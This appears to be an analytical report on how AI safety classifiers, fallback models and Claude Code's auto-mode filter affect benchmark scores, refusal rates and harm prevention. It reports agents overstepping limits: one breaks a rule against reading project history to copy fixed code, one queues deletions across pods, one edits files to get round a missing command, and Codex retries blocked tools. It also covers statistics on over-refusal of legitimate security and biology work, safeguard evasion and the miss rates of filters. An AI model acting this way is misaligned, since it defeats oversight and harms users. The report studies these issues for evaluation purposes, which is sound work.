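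All of the long-horizon tasks and nearly all of the biosecurity and drug development tasks ended in refusals. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only seven of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model's ability with Opus 5's because so few tasks remained and they varied in difficulty. This is the main weakness of scoring only the tasks the filter left untouched. On TxBench-PP, that score would depend on seven tasks that the filter had in effect selected.

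Most refusals on the biosecurity benchmarks came almost immediately, which suggests that an input classifier blocked the request. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the agent had started its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four shell commands. In 40% of these runs, it had opened an .h5ad file, which biologists use to store data on individual cells.

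The classifier probably reacted to the data, which entered the conversation when the agent opened the file. A developer who tests a filter only on task descriptions would therefore miss many of these blocks. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model to avoid losing completed analysis.

Refusals depended heavily on the type of biology. Fable 5.1 never refused a task about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish. It would count genetic differences between a sample and a reference genome, but tended to refuse to interpret human variants, for example to assess how they affect a person's response to drugs. The same agent and filter could therefore work very differently for a company that studies mice than for one that studies patients.

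Refusal rates also varied with the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, 49.3% of runs in a harness called Pi ended in refusals, compared with 16.8% in Claude Code. Pi had the higher rate on every benchmark that LatchBio tested. With Opus 5, however, Claude Code had the higher rate on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. A harness adds its own instructions to each request and controls how much of a file the model receives, and either could change what the classifier flags. Claude Code's automatic fallback might also have hidden some of Fable 5.1's blocks, but then we'd expect it to have hidden some of Opus 5's too. Whatever the cause, a block rate measured in one harness is weak evidence of the rate in another. A company that moved its agent from Claude Code to Pi could see nearly three times as many interruptions without changing the model or the filter.

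### Every task blocked, or none

Block rates differed widely between two coding benchmarks from June. On *ProgramBench*, where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, Fable 5's filter reportedly blocked all 200 tasks.

Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, a second-hand account, reports that the model completed none of the questions itself but still came top. The ranking most likely counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. If blocked questions counted as failures, Fable 5 would score zero, and if they were excluded, there would be nothing left to score. If fallback answers counted, its score would mostly or entirely reflect the work of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a milder version of this in its own cybersecurity tests, where Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept triggering fallback.

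At the other extreme, Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports no blocks on 200 tasks that might sound more sensitive. Compagna, who works at the software security company Endor Labs, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and had it fix vulnerabilities from real open-source projects without breaking the software. He inspected the conversations and found no refusals, blocking errors or cybersecurity flags. If these tasks are typical of such work, this result means the true block rate is probably below 1.5%.

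Both results fit Anthropic's published categories fairly well. Anthropic lists patching as a benign use, while ProgramBench resembles reverse engineering, which attackers also use to look for weaknesses. Knowing that an agent does security work therefore isn't enough to predict how often the filter will interrupt it.

Because nothing was blocked, all three scoring rules give the same result on Compagna's tasks. Fable 5 kept the software working in 59.8% of them and passed the security tests in 19.0%. Fifteen runs that exceeded the 40-minute limit and 38 in which Compagna confirmed cheating affected these scores. In most of those 38, the model reproduced a fix it had memorized in training. In September, Endor Labs reported that Fable 5.1 kept the software working in 87.2% of tasks. That improvement can't have come from a more permissive filter, because the June run had no blocks to remove.

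All of these results are from June, when Anthropic was still using the filter it launched with. Anthropic replaced the cybersecurity classifier on July 1, so the ProgramBench and Endor Labs rates might be different now.

### Why none of these runs measures residual harm

The harm that remains with a filter on depends partly on what the filter misses, but these benchmarks consist almost entirely of legitimate tasks, so the filter has few chances to miss anything. If blocks count as failures, a filter that blocked nothing would get the best possible score, so a developer who chose filters by that score alone would have no reason to use one.

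LatchBio's biosecurity tasks come closest to testing harmful requests. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on viral escape (how viruses evade immunity) and antimicrobial resistance, and Anthropic may well consider many of those refusals correct. But LatchBio counted how often the model refused and didn't assess whether an answer would have helped someone cause harm, so these tasks can't provide a miss rate either.

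An agent can also do damage while working on a legitimate task, for example by deleting files it should have kept. Most of these benchmarks probably wouldn't detect this, because they score the finished work. In Agents' Last Exam, the agent can write only to its output folder on a virtual machine, so there is little it can damage. The same agent could damage far more on a company's live servers.

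In one of Compagna's cheating cases, the filter didn't stop the violation and the score didn't reflect it. The instructions prohibited looking through the project's history, but the agent did so anyway, found an earlier version of the code without the vulnerability, and pasted it in. This broke a rule without causing real harm, and Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers aren't designed to catch it. Compagna found it only because he had set up a separate check for cheating and examined the suspicious runs. Measuring residual harm would require similar checks for harmful actions, on tasks where the agent has a real opportunity to take them.

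## Before and after: filters changed on a deployed model

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in the two months after launch without renaming the model. It made these changes for its own reasons, but outsiders can treat them as natural experiments by comparing results before and after. The results are harder to interpret than those of controlled experiments because Anthropic chose the dates, sometimes changed more than one thing and published few error rates. But people were using the product, and some evaluators tested it under both the old and the new filters.

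| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| June 10 | Anthropic announces that its hidden limits on AI-development requests will become visible | Flagged requests go openly to Opus 4.8 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model | No access |
| July 1 | The model returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks during coding and debugging |
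| By August 7 | Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback model | A more capable model takes over after a block |
| August 7 | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

### From hidden limits to visible fallbacks

At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, if someone was working on frontier language models, for example by building a training pipeline or designing an AI chip. It handled requests about biology or cybersecurity differently. In his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted the system card passage that disclosed this policy on AI development.

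Anthropic soon backed down. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. According to the announcement that Willison reproduced, from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason.

This change could raise the measured block rate even if the classifier flagged the same requests. An evaluator counting fallbacks would have found none on AI-development tasks before the change and some after it. Task completion could rise or fall. Claude Code users got Opus 4.8 instead of a weakened Fable 5, which may have been an improvement, but developers using the API without fallback got no answer instead of a weakened one.

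There was little time to measure any of this. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new cybersecurity classifier.

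### Mercor's repeat tests

Mercor, which tests models on professional tasks, ran Fable 5 on two benchmarks before launch and again after its return. In the integration half of APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, the agent builds and connects systems. In the observability half, it uses logs and measurements like those a live service produces to diagnose software failures, much like the login repair. APEX-Agents has tasks from corporate law, investment banking and management consulting.

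The table combines Mercor's July comparison with the Opus 4.8 scores from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). The approximate scores follow from Fable 5's 26-point lead over Opus 4.8 on observability.

| Benchmark | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Change in points | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 | 45.3% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 | about 44% |
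| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 | about 47% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 | 42.5% |

The overall APEX-SWE score is the average of the two halves, so observability accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop. Fable 5 kept first place, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 20 points to 9.5.

We can estimate how often the filter must have intervened to cause the observability drop. Mercor reports that blocked prompts went to Opus 4.8 but doesn't specify how it scored them. If it accepted Opus 4.8's answers, each rerouted run lost about 26 points on average, so Opus 4.8 must have taken over about three-quarters of the runs. If it counted blocks as failures, each blocked run lost about 70 points, and blocks in 28% of runs would be enough to cause the drop. Both estimates assume that the blocked runs were about as hard as the rest.

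For integration, the same calculation gives 14% of runs if fallback answers are accepted, or 3% if blocks count as failures. Fable 5 had a larger lead over Opus 4.8 on observability, so fallbacks would lower the score more there even if the filter intervened equally often in both halves. But the larger lead would explain a drop of only about four points, so the filter probably intervened much more often during debugging. This is plausible because finding a fault and finding a vulnerability both involve searching existing code for mistakes, while integration work mostly adds new code.

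Mercor concluded that the new classifier doesn't lower performance on professional-services work. That is true of the APEX-Agents score, but the score could hardly have shown a drop if Mercor accepted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. In the June tests, Opus 4.8 scored within three points of Fable 5, and the margin of error was about four points, so the filter could have rerouted every task without clearly changing the result. It probably rerouted very few, since contracts and spreadsheets contain little that a cybersecurity classifier would flag, but only a count of fallbacks could confirm this.

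### Why BridgeBench collapsed and Arena barely moved

BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, reported a much larger drop in Fable 5's debugging score after the model's return, from 86.2 to 25.9. The filter had rerouted nine of 12 TypeScript tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeBench gave each of those nine a zero.

The zeros can explain nearly all of the drop. If the filter reroutes nine of 12 tasks and the other three still average 86.2, the overall average falls to 21.6, even though the model is as good at debugging as before. The reported score is slightly higher than 25, the most that 12 equally weighted tasks could average with nine zeros, so the debugging score must include other tasks or use different weights.

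If BridgeBench had accepted the fallback model's answers, the same blocks would have lowered the score much less. On Mercor's observability tasks, Opus 4.8 scored about 63% as much as Fable 5 did in June. If that ratio also held on BridgeBench, the nine rerouted tasks would have averaged about 54 and the whole set about 62. A drop from 86 to 62 is still bad, but it's less than half the drop BridgeBench reported.

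The two benchmarks may have recorded similar filter behavior. BridgeBench's nine out of 12 is 75%, and Mercor's observability drop implies about 74% if Mercor accepted fallback answers. The match could be a coincidence, because BridgeBench's figure comes from only 12 tasks and Mercor's depends on an assumption about scoring.

Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Fable 5's Arena ratings reportedly barely changed after the new classifier was added. This is compatible with the BridgeBench results, though the two seem to conflict.

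One reason is that the work was different. Arena's code comparisons are largely about building websites and web apps, which resembles Mercor's integration half, where the score also barely changed. Another is that occasional fallbacks don't affect votes much. On June 11, Fable 5 led Arena's code ranking with 1,665 points, 98 more than Claude Opus 4.7 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). A 98-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. If the new classifier rerouted one request in ten, and the fallback model won half of its comparisons with Opus 4.7, Fable 5's win rate would fall from 64% to 62%, and its lead would shrink by only about ten points.

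Arena also has little baseline data from June. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena added Fable 5 to the code ranking on June 10, two days before the suspension. On July 12, Arena recalculated Fable 5's code, vision, document and search scores using only votes from July 1 onward, in effect treating the returned model as a new system. The changelog doesn't mention the same correction for the text and agent leaderboards, so their scores may combine votes from before and after the filter change.

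*Claude's Benchmark Problems* had warned that any score measured with the classifiers on would be a "moving target", because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Arena's reset is one way to handle this, but readers of the current leaderboard need an archived June score to see whether the filter change made a difference.

### Other explanations for Mercor's drop

The drop in debugging is unlikely to be due to chance. Mercor gave the June APEX-SWE score a margin of error of 6.2 points. If that is a 95% interval and the July run had a similar one, chance would rarely produce a difference above about nine points. The overall score fell by 10.7. Scores on the observability half vary more because it has fewer tasks, but its 19-point change is still well above the 12 or so points that chance might produce. The changes on integration and APEX-Agents are small enough to be noise.

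A general decline in the model is also unlikely. Anthropic described new safeguards, not a new model, though outsiders can't check whether it also changed how it runs the model. If Fable 5 had become worse at everything, its integration score should have fallen by much more than two points. A uniform two-point decline would leave about 17 points of the observability drop unexplained. Some other change that affected only debugging could still have contributed.

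Anthropic may have made filter changes besides the July classifier between Mercor's two runs, the first of which took place before Fable 5 launched. In June, Anthropic announced on its developer account that it was tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, according to a copy of the post in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. If that tuning reduced blocks, the July classifier must have added more blocks than the net drop suggests. The filters on Mercor's early access may also have differed from those the public got.

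Evaluators also change their methods. In June, Mercor reported 45.0% on APEX-Agents, with 924,000 tokens and 22.6 steps per run. In July, it reported the same result as 43.6%, with about 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps. Both posts list 246 of 480 tasks as solved, so Mercor may have recalculated the averages or changed what it counts as a step. The 1.4-point difference between the posts is almost five times the 0.3-point drop that Mercor reported in July.

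The counts of solved tasks, 246 in June and 243 in July, seem to include any task that the agent solved at least once. Mercor ran each task four times, and 246 of 480 is 51%, which is higher than the average success rate in a single run. This kind of count can hide many interruptions, because a task still counts as solved if the agent is blocked in one run and succeeds in another.

Another coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, now publishes two numbers that make such interruptions easier to spot. It runs three trials per model and reports both pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one trial, and pass^3, the share solved in all three (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Suppose an agent finishes a task 90% of the time, and a new filter then stops one run in five at random, lowering that to 72%. Pass@3 drops only from 99.9% to 97.8%, while pass^3 drops from 73% to 37%.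 Someone who uses the agent every day would notice the drop in pass^3 much more.

I think the new classifier caused most of the drop on observability. I'm much less sure how many runs it interrupted, because the estimate depends heavily on how Mercor scored them.

### What the July classifier prevented

The safety benefit is harder to measure. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

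This figure covers one known technique. It doesn't measure how often the classifier misses harmful cybersecurity requests in general, or how well it handles a reworded version of the technique or an attacker who has studied the classifier. Even with the known technique, if each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. Anthropic didn't publish the old classifier's block rate for this technique, so we can't calculate the improvement.

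The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards in place before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed both sets were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about the overall protection, but it doesn't measure how much the July classifier added.

Anthropic's own account implies that the change prevented little serious harm, because the classifier mainly blocked help that people could get elsewhere. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could do what the report had demonstrated. It described this work as routine defensive security and said the jailbreak reached only the safety margin or ambiguous requests.

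The fallback makes the benefit even harder to judge. The classifier blocks 99% of these requests on Fable 5, but blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found capable of the same work. Users may therefore still get help, depending on how Opus 4.8 and its own safeguards respond.

There are still reasons to want the new classifier. Attackers may be able to develop a technique that reaches only low-risk behavior today into something worse, and blocking it early makes that harder. The government may also have judged the danger differently from Anthropic. Without the stricter filter, Fable 5 might have been suspended for longer, and it would have completed no tasks during that time.

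But most of the people the change hindered were doing legitimate work. Anthropic published no rate for the additional false blocks, but Mercor's test gives some idea of their effect. An engineer with jobs like those in the observability half would have seen her agent's success rate fall from about 70% to about 50%, though she presumably never used the technique the change was meant to block.

### The August biology update

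The August update, by contrast, loosened the filter on biology queries. Fable 5 had launched with almost all of them blocked, which Anthropic says was intentional. A narrower filter wasn't ready, and Anthropic considered the risk of someone using the model to develop a biological weapon too serious to rely on an unfinished one. It also didn't want to delay the model for everyone else.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, describing benign uses in much more detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still responded to harmful and dual-use research content.

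In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The gains should be largest for everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms, and for education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When LatchBio later tested Fable 5.1, nearly all drug development tasks ended in refusals, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

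The effect on a long health-related task could be large. If the old classifier had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking each check, independently of the others, only 35% of ten-check tasks would run without a block. Cutting that rate by 85%, to 1.5%, would raise the share to 86%. The change might not help an agent that designs molecules for a drug company.

Anthropic didn't publish a miss rate for the new classifier. It says only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean it misses 1% of such requests or 10%. A miss rate would help show whether the 85% came from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one.

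The retraining probably both improved the classifier's accuracy and moved its boundary. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at detecting subtle differences, and its diagram shows the boundary closer to dual-use content, with a smaller safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary is therefore more likely to reach something dangerous than it was in June. Testing the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests would show whether the better accuracy makes up for the smaller margin.

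### A different model after the block

By the August update, Anthropic had also changed the fallback model from Opus 4.8, named in its June 30 announcement, to Opus 5, named in its August 7 announcement. Its description of the biology update mentions Opus 5 without saying that the model is new, so a developer could easily have missed the change.

Changing the fallback model affects how many tasks an agent completes, even if the filter blocks the same requests. On Frontier-Bench, the classifiers intervened in 26% of Fable 5's trials. Opus 4.8 alone scored 18.7% on the benchmark, and Opus 5 scored 44.4%. If each fallback model matched its overall score on those trials, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would add about 6.7 points to Fable 5's score, raising it from 33.7% to about 40%. This is a rough estimate, because a model that takes over partway through a task may do worse than one that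 starts it.

A benchmark score could therefore improve between June and August because the filter blocks less, the fallback model is better, or the main model has changed. Counting blocks as failures removes the effect of a better fallback model, and recording which model wrote each answer would help separate all three causes. Anthropic's 85% figure is a reduction in fallbacks, not a change in task completion, so a better fallback model can't have produced it directly.

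The new fallback model also changes what happens to a harmful request after Fable 5's classifier blocks it. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't give a malicious user as much help, but the effect of the switch depends on how Opus 5 compares with Opus 4.8, the previous fallback. If Opus 5 is the more capable of the two in biology, a correctly blocked request that also gets past Opus 5's own safeguards could receive better help than it would have in June.

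Some leaderboards already name the fallback model. In Doroshenko's June digest, one entry reads "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". A label like this would show whether a result came from before or after the switch to Opus 5, but it would not have shown the July change to the cybersecurity classifier, because the fallback model stayed the same.

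## Evidence from deployed agents and their users

Records from real use cover the work people actually give their agents, rather than tasks an evaluator chose for a benchmark. Most of these records come from companies that build or sell the filters, and outsiders can rarely check the data. The most detailed records are for Claude Code's auto mode, and an independent team has also tested its action filter.

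### How auto mode decides

Anthropic tried other inputs for auto mode's classifier before settling on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier is a language model with a long set of instructions. It first compares the action with more than 20 block rules, which cover actions like destroying data, disabling logs and skipping code review. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages the project already declares. Finally, it assesses whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent decided to do by itself counts as unauthorized, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission.

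### What the error rates mean for a long session

Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode:

| Stage | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees. The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterward.

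If false blocks were independent and hit 0.4% of checked calls, 67% of sessions with 100 checked calls would run without one, but only 13% of sessions with 500 would. The first pass alone would interrupt 59% of sessions with ten checked calls, so the second pass makes long sessions practical.

After most false blocks, the agent should only need to retry. The larger risk is that three blocks in a row stop an unattended session. This would almost never happen if errors were independent, but a retry often resembles the blocked action and so may be blocked too. If each retry had a 50% chance of another block, a quarter of first false blocks would lead to three in a row. That could stop up to about one in ten unattended sessions of 100 calls.

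The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. An engineer who asks an agent to get the login service working again hasn't agreed to a database reset.

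Other companies may see more false blocks than Anthropic's employees did, at least until they list their own repositories and domains as trusted. Anthropic recommends doing this so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work.

### Vague instructions

The independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found far higher error rates. The team gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many requests were vague, and the correct targets were next to similar ones that the agent had no permission to touch.

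The classifier checked 160 of the agent's actions. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be ambiguous, so they warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's. But the gap shows that low error rates on ordinary coding may not hold when an agent handles vague requests about live systems.

Another 93 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project folder, and 51 of those were unsafe. For instance, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them. Including these edits raises the miss rate to 81.0%. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, where a live system's state is less likely to be in an editable project file.

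The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. The largest gain was in service restart tasks, from 14 to 19 of 32, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the classifier blocking unauthorized restarts. But by their count, the classifier made only one correct block in that group and 13 false ones. One correct block can't account for five more safe completions, so much of the gain may be chance variation between runs.

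### Newer figures, but no new false block rate

By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

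The 0.4% false block rate applies to an older classifier, and Anthropic published no such rate for the new version. The extra context may have made the new version more accurate, or may only have made it block more.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

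Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding their review to auto mode would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

This filter reduces interruptions for people who used to approve each action, even though it wrongly blocks some actions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. People who previously ran the agent with no checks would be interrupted more often.

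Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August and extended this to every plan in version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). But Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a session starts with manual approval if auto mode is unavailable, for example because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off on its servers. Reliability data from these months may therefore combine sessions that started in auto mode with sessions that started with manual approval.

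Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside company it hired, attempted 720 prompt injection attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode or other safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two of 2,160 attempts, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison wants more independent confirmation before accepting that auto mode has solved the problem.

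### How much harm did auto mode prevent?

Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users choose the mode, so this isn't a controlled comparison. One engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain riskier work, and auto mode will look safer even if its classifier has no effect. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

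Anthropic describes three serious actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Preventing that could justify many false blocks, but we can't estimate how often auto mode stops such actions from three selected examples.

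The number of actions a classifier blocks doesn't show how much harm it prevents. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a 0.4% false block rate, mistaken denials alone would appear in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls. Someone would have to review the denials to find out how many were correct.

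### How fewer than 5% of sessions can include almost all of a biologist's

Gusto's 10% concerns auto mode, whereas Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, safeguards triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions, concerns the classifiers that send requests to a fallback model. That figure is an average over all users, so it can be accurate even if some professions are blocked almost every time. The numbers in this table are invented:

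| Type of session | Share of all sessions | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional biology | 1% | 95% |
| Security work | 3% | 40% |
| Everything else | 96% | 2% |

The overall fallback rate is about 4%, but a biologist would trigger a fallback in nearly every session. This is roughly what happened at launch, when Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology queries.

Session length has a similar effect. A brief question and an overnight agent run each count as one session, but the overnight run goes through many more checks, so it is far more likely to be blocked at least once. Because blocks cluster by subject and sessions vary in length, a developer should measure the fallback rate on their own agent's work and count affected tasks as well as affected sessions.

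### Refusals at a cyberdefense competition

The best-known data on refusals of legitimate requests come from security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI studied 2,390 single-turn conversations from a US competition where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The hardening group may be small, since 43.8% could be as few as seven refusals out of 16.

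Campbell and colleagues measured refusals by the models rather than blocks by a filter. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't help" and did not describe a separate filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Changing an agent's filters would probably leave most refusals like these in place. The results are also limited to models from 2024.

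The 12.2% already includes vague, unhelpful answers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, misreads it as the rate of outright refusals and says that adding such answers would raise it.

The phrase search also flagged half of a 200-reply sample, while human reviewers judged only 35% to be refusals, so the team treats its rates as upper bounds. But the search flagged only 12.2% of all replies, so refusals must have been overrepresented in the sample. The reported 80% agreement between the search and the reviewers implies that the search wrongly flagged about 35 replies and missed about five refusals among the 100 it didn't flag. If those proportions held for all replies, the errors would nearly cancel out and the true refusal rate would be about 12%.

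Stating that the work was authorized didn't reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other requests. When a model rewrote the requests to remove those phrases, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Other changes in wording could explain some of this drop, but the result suggests that adding "you are authorized" to an agent's instructions may increase refusals.

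The experiments on recovery after a block and a case from ordinary use both suggest that agents can rephrase a request or try again. Campbell and colleagues argue that they can't, and that refusals will therefore hurt agents more than people.

### Antivirus rules as an accidental action filter

In June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site using certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often use to fetch malware. Sophos security software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later, and about ten minutes after that it tried several more variations. It then switched to another built-in tool, bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked.

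Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes this case and a week of data from Windows computers. The company wrote its rules to catch intruders, but they also filter the actions of any agent on the machine. Counted by machines affected, 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits linked to agents were for attempts to access stored credentials, and 28.8% were for running suspicious code. The most common credential rule blocks programs from decrypting login data saved in a browser. A popular add-on for coding agents decrypts this data to automate browsing.

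Sophos considers the browsing almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should block it. Someone measuring task completion would count this as a false block, but a security team may want to keep the rule.

Auto mode's denials include a reason and an instruction not to work around the block. Sophos doesn't say what message Codex received, but an agent that gets only an ordinary error can't easily distinguish a security block from a broken tool. Trying another tool is useful when the first one is broken, but it also gives a harmful action more chances to get through.

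These rules can change without the agent's developer knowing. Sophos adjusted one that was more than five years old because commands written by agents kept triggering it. After such an update, an agent may complete more tasks even though its model, harness and official filters haven't changed. The Hacker News, a security news site, suggests relaxing some rules for known agents while still blocking access to credentials. An exception for a known agent would still apply if an attacker hijacked the agent.

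The percentages are shares of rule hits, not block rates. Sophos didn't report how many agent sessions ran that week, so we can't calculate how often its software interrupted one.

### A blocked investigation

Filters also hindered the investigation of a serious attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Safety Penalty*, published in August by Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself, and Talos says this delayed the response.

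Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tried several commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. That sounds like filters blocking the requests, while Talos's wording suggests that a model refused. The disclosure doesn't name the providers or say how many requests failed or how long the delay lasted. It does say that the AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) cites an official account of the incident and reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work.

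The case shows that a filter can block urgent, legitimate work, but not how often this happens. Talos advises security teams to audit their refusal rates but doesn't publish its own. Companies that had no trouble with the filters are unlikely to write about it, and attackers wouldn't report being stopped by them.

Cisco Talos also suggests automatically sending refused requests to a less restricted model that the security team controls. In a follow-up, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Talos argues that teams should set their own limits in the agent's harness. Rerouting refused requests would let more investigations finish, but the provider's filter would no longer prevent harm, because every request it blocked would go to a model without that filter. The team's own action filter would then have to catch any dangerous command, including any the agent picked up from the attack code it was analyzing.

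## The same model with and without its filters: what an unfiltered record is worth

Security teams that keep running into blocks can also ask the provider to loosen the filter. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for verified customers, up from one before October 2026. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access adds tests of critical systems such as power grids. The levels use the same Claude models with different safeguards, so comparing an agent's results across levels comes close to isolating the filter's effect.

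### Fifty trials at each level of access

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with its default filters and at two of these levels. It used CyScenarioBench, which has ten challenges, and gave the model five attempts at each. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, describes the tasks as multi-stage attacks in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

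| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default filters | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the run | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed 68% of the attacks, but someone who saw only the first row might conclude that it can't carry out attacks like these. If the 50 trials were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%, but the uncertainty is larger because the trials repeat the same ten challenges.

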